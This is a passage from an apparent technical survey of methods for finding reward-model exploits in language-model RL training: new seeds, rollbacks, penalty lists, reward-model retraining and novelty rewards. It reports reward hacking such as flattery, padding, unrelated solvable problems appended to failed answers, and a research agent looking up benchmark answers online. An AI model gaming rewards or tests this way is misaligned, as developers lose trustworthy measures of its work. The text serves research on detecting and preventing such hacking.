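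New prompts can also expose flaws that the old ones didn't. For example, a reward model might overrate confidence only on medical questions, which the old prompts didn't include. Reordering the same prompts is a smaller change, because it may change which exploit gets ahead early but can't add new kinds of questions. To measure the effect of sampling luck alone, researchers should keep the prompt order fixed, since many training programs reshuffle the prompts when the seed changes.

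A developer with the budget for 20 runs could use one starting model for all of them or run five seeds of each of four models. If an exploit appears in 5% of runs from every model, either plan has a 36% chance of missing it. If it appears in 30% of runs from one model and never in runs from the others, the mixed plan has a 17% chance of missing it, compared with just over 75% for 20 runs of a model chosen at random. Spreading the runs is never worse on average than picking one model at random. The mixed plan's chance of missing an exploit is the geometric mean of the four models' chances over 20 runs each, while the random pick's chance is their arithmetic mean, which is always at least as large.

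Shorter runs would reduce the compute needed for restarts, but they miss exploits that take hold late. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a mathematics model against three reward models that write out their judgements. Two of the runs reached a perfect training reward within 50–100 steps, after the policy learned to follow a failed answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The third progressed smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed, so a search that stopped every run at step 200 would have missed this collapse.

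### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

A restart discards everything the policy has learned, while a rollback resumes training from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began, usually with different settings.

*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback used while training a research agent with 9 billion parameters. The agent searches the web and inspects images for up to 75 rounds before it answers, and a language model scores its answer against the correct one from 0 to 1. Late in training, entropy fell sharply, the score stopped improving, and the agent kept repeating a narrow set of searches.

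Entropy also falls when a policy becomes rightly confident, so the researchers look for two signs together:

$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\geq\delta_H\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\leq\delta_a$$

Here $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ are moving averages of token entropy and of the judge's score at update $u$, and $w$ is the number of updates in the window. The first condition requires a large fall in entropy, and the second requires a flat score. If both hold for several checks in a row, the program restores the policy and optimiser state from before the collapse, raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate by a quarter.

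In the reported run, Tai and colleagues rolled training back to step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, the policy moved away from the reference more slowly, and the agent scored 42.3% on a browsing benchmark, higher than the original continuation. This suggests that the first attempt had stalled too early. But this was a single run with five new steps, and they changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate. Another attempt from step 20 with the old settings might also have done better by luck.

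A trigger based on low entropy and a flat score can't fully separate collapse from convergence, because a policy that has reached the highest possible score shows both. The resumed run gives better evidence. If it passes the old plateau, the policy had not finished learning, and if it repeatedly returns to the same level, convergence becomes more likely.

The trigger would also miss much reward hacking. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores for hundreds of steps while the responses get worse, so the second condition may never hold. A developer would do better to watch a score from an independent judge.

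Rolling back a few steps takes much less time than restarting the run. Tai and colleagues took an average of 25 minutes per step to generate rollouts after the first five steps, so repeating five steps takes about two hours of generation, compared with nearly ten hours for all 25 steps.

How far back to restart depends on when the exploit got its lead. If flattery is already in 10% of rollouts at the checkpoint and padding is in 0.1%, a batch of 256 contains about 26 flattering replies and usually no padded ones, so a rerun will probably end in flattery again. An old checkpoint may also contain the unwanted behaviour. In one rollout from step 16, the agent in *Long-MDR* recognised which benchmark its question came from and visited GitHub and Hugging Face pages to look for the answer. Returning to step 20 wouldn't undo any learning that had encouraged this.

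Rollbacks could also show when a run's eventual exploit became fixed. A researcher could start ten new runs from each of several checkpoints of that run. If those from step 10 end in different exploits and those from step 40 all end in flattery, the outcome became fixed between those two steps.

For reward hacking specifically, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rolling back to the last clean checkpoint, doubling the KL penalty's weight and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. It offers no experiment to support this, but the odds formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of doubling the weight. In the earlier example with two exploits, raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the odds of B to A from about 2,200 to 15. B would still dominate, but A would make up about 6% of responses at the optimum instead of 0.05%, so it would stay easy to find.

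A rollback may not always be necessary. *IR³* (2026), which tries to remove reward hacking from models after RLHF, reports that on many prompts a model that hacks still produces some high-reward responses with legitimate features if sampled several times. One of its methods selects and reinforces these responses.

### Blocking each exploit and training again

Most restarted runs settle into an exploit that the developer has already seen. If the true probabilities match the counts in the earlier example (70%, 20%, 5% and 5%), seeing all four exploits takes about 30 runs on average. If the developer could remove the reward for each exploit after finding it, and each new run settled into one of the remaining exploits, four runs would be enough.

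Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this within a single run, using reward models trained on human preferences. Their method, Dynalize, has three parts:

- Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 rollouts with their scores and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to favour.
- If it finds a new flaw in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description and adds it to a list of penalties.
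- A smaller model checks every later rollout against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

The method found 20 flaws in counselling replies and 15 in short stories when a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on each task. The counselling flaws included asking several questions at once and giving unrequested lectures on psychology. Flaws in the stories included garbled fragments of text and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

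These counts overstate the number of distinct exploits. At least five of the 20 counselling penalties are for some form of unrequested explanation, although a second check was supposed to remove duplicates. The list also depends on a language model's judgement of which flaws raise the reward model's score, made without testing whether removing a flaw would lower it.

More importantly, the penalties may not have been needed to find these flaws. When Baldo and colleagues trained the counselling model without penalties, more than 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 flaws, and the average reply showed more than four. A careful reader of those replies could have found many of the flaws.

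The unpenalised run also doesn't fully fit the idea that a policy settles into one exploit. A coding hack usually earns full reward on its own, so a policy gains nothing by adding another. With a learned reward model, a policy can earn extra reward for each flaw it exploits, and the counselling policy exploited several in the same reply. The stories did narrow to one theme, and by the end almost all of them contained the word "galactic". So a policy can use several exploits at once and still lose most of its variety in other respects.

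Blocked exploits may not disappear for good. The method drops a penalty when no sampled rollout in a step triggers it. The penalty for excessive length in stories was added at step 25, later dropped, and added again at step 45, so the policy had evidently kept the ability to pad its stories. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of responses would be absent from about 60% of batches of 512, so a single clean batch is weak evidence that it has gone.

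The penalties worked fairly well as a defence. Late in training, the counselling model scored 3.84 out of 6 on an outside benchmark with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The story model scored 60.8 out of 100 with them and 56.0 without.

#### Repairing the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it. The policy hacked the new reward model as well, mostly through flaws that hadn't come up the first time.

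This is good evidence that a policy can still find other exploits after the known ones are stopped. It doesn't prove that the first policy overlooked the later exploits, because retraining may have created new flaws while removing old ones. Accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so the developers couldn't have used this standard measure to tell which flaws remained.

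Changing the task without changing the reward model had a smaller effect. When the policy held conversations of up to four turns with a simulated patient, the method found 13 flaws, some of which matched flaws found in single replies.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its attack searches for responses that the reward model scores above an ordinary good answer but that an uncertainty measure based on two reward models marks as unreliable. The method adds about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses, trains a new reward model from scratch and repeats the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

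The two results are compatible, because failing to find more exploits with one method doesn't rule them out. If the uncertainty measure depends on disagreement between the two reward models, the attack will miss flaws they share. For example, both might overrate a confident tone because they were trained on similar human choices, and ordinary reinforcement learning would still find that flaw.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the search for exploits and the defence against them develop together. A "Hacker" policy searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, without any direct reward for it. Blocking one exploit could therefore weaken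 related ones, and finding one could lead to others. The paper reports results on detection and transfer, but not on how many separate exploits a search can find.

#### A search with known answers

The share of all exploits that these studies found is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of a reward model's flaws. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) got a partial answer with a different kind of reward in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They turned 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and bankruptcy, into simulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed strategies, and a second model worked out their consequences and scored them.

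Whenever the policy found a loophole, the program added a rule against it to the prompt. Later strategies that broke the rule received no reward. The table shows what share of the historical amendments each method rediscovered with the same number of rollouts.

| Search method | Amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Sampling from the untrained policy | 54% |
| Sampling again after each new rule, without training | 43% |
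| Evolving the prompts | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning with a new rule after each find | 61% |

Training helped, but simple sampling did nearly as well. On 20 fictional rule systems with planted loopholes, sampling found 61% of the loopholes, compared with 52% for reinforcement learning. Before starting dozens of training runs, a developer should therefore try using the same compute to sample from the starting policy.

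A single broad strategy can also inflate these figures. In the airline simulation, one plan that combined several tricks matched nine of the ten known amendments.

Liu and colleagues continued five of the searches for 100 iterations and found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. In most of the simulations, new loopholes kept appearing long after the best score had stopped rising. But many later strategies kept the old mechanism and only adapted to the wording of the new rules, so the totals aren't counts of independent flaws. Even the search with 64 loopholes recovered only 70% of the known amendments.

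They also tested a partial restart in three simulations. Every three steps, they reset the small set of weights that training had changed but kept the list of rules. Runs with resets recovered 67% of the amendments on average, compared with 70% without them. That difference probably amounts to a single amendment, so the resets had no noticeable effect. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 recovered 80%, which is modest evidence that a higher temperature can help in this setting.

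The other starting models Liu and colleagues tried, from the Qwen and Gemma families, recovered 46% to 52% of the amendments. Combining the results of all five models would show whether they miss the same loopholes or different ones. For a developer choosing between new seeds and new models, that matters more than each model's recovery rate.

### Rewarding responses for being different

Instead of blocking known exploits, a developer can reward the policy for leaving the common ones. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, do this for correct solutions to problems. The policy generates eight solutions to each problem, and a larger language model groups them by overall method, ignoring differences in wording. If $f$ solutions share a method, each one's advantage becomes

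$$\frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}\times A$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose six solutions succeed by method A, one succeeds by method B and one fails. GRPO gives every success an advantage of 0.38, so method A gets six times as much total reinforcement as method B. With $\alpha=1$, each A solution gets an advantage of only 0.063, and the two methods get the same total.

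The method seems to preserve variety among correct solutions. Hu and colleagues had people compare the trained 7-billion-parameter model with the model before reinforcement learning on 20 hard competition problems. Within 32 attempts, the trained model covered more of the known human methods on four problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the earlier model found two. This comparison doesn't show what ordinary GRPO would have covered. In a separate test on the same kind of problem, the new method had a higher average success rate than GRPO over budgets of up to 256 attempts (0.335 against 0.273).

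The formula would be limited as a search for exploits, partly because it only rescales GRPO's advantages, which are all zero when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Once one exploit has taken over, a rare one that earns the same reward would therefore get no boost. The inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues avoids this because it changes the rewards before computing advantages.

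The correction also applies to failures. If four rollouts fail in the same way, each gets a quarter of the usual penalty, while a single failed attempt at something new gets the full penalty. The correction would therefore discourage an exploit that needs several tries to work more than it would discourage a familiar mistake.

The method compares only the responses within one group. It therefore doesn't take earlier groups into account and, like inverse probability scaling, can't reward an exploit that no response in the group uses. Hu and colleagues trace the general idea to 2011 work on novelty search and to later quality-diversity algorithms, which keep an archive of earlier finds and reward candidates that are good and differ from those in the archive. They also describe a 2025 successor for language models, DARLING, which learns to group answers by meaning and rewards quality and diversity.

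Automated red-teaming has a similar problem: an attacker model trained to write prompts that make another model misbehave can settle on one reliable attack. Adding a reward for being unlike earlier attacks changes which attack earns the most. If one attack works 90% of the time and another 60%, a reward for success alone favours the first. Once the first has become common and loses 0.5 for similarity, its average reward falls from 0.9 to 0.4, below the second's 0.6.

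The same design could search for exploits in a reward model, with an archive of known exploits in place of earlier attacks. It would also need an independent judge, because a new response with a high score may be a good answer. Unlike Mesh Learning's prefixes, a novelty reward can lead to exploits that nobody has listed, but it can also produce many variations of nonsense if the reward model scores nonsense highly.

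### Cost and coverage

The table compares the methods as ways of finding exploits in a learned reward model. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from other rewards or from legitimate solutions.

| Method | Main cost | What it is likely to find | Status for reward model exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | One full run per seed | Exploits that a fair share of runs end in | Inferred from coding tasks |
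| New starting models or prompts | One run each, plus preparation | Exploits that are very rare under the original setup | Inferred, mostly from coding tasks |
| Rollback | The steps since the checkpoint | Alternatives still within reach at the checkpoint | Inferred from one research agent |
| Penalties during training | One run, with a judge checking every rollout | 13 to 20 flaws per run, with some overlap | Tested |
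| Repairing the reward model and retraining | New data, a new reward model and a new run | Mostly different flaws after one repair | Tested, with conflicting results on whether the search runs dry |
| Rewards for rare strategies | A judge grouping the rollouts for every prompt | Strategies that already appear occasionally | Inferred from correct solutions |
| Novelty rewards with an archive | Comparison with all earlier finds, plus an independent judge | Possibly exploits that nobody has listed | Inferred from red-teaming |
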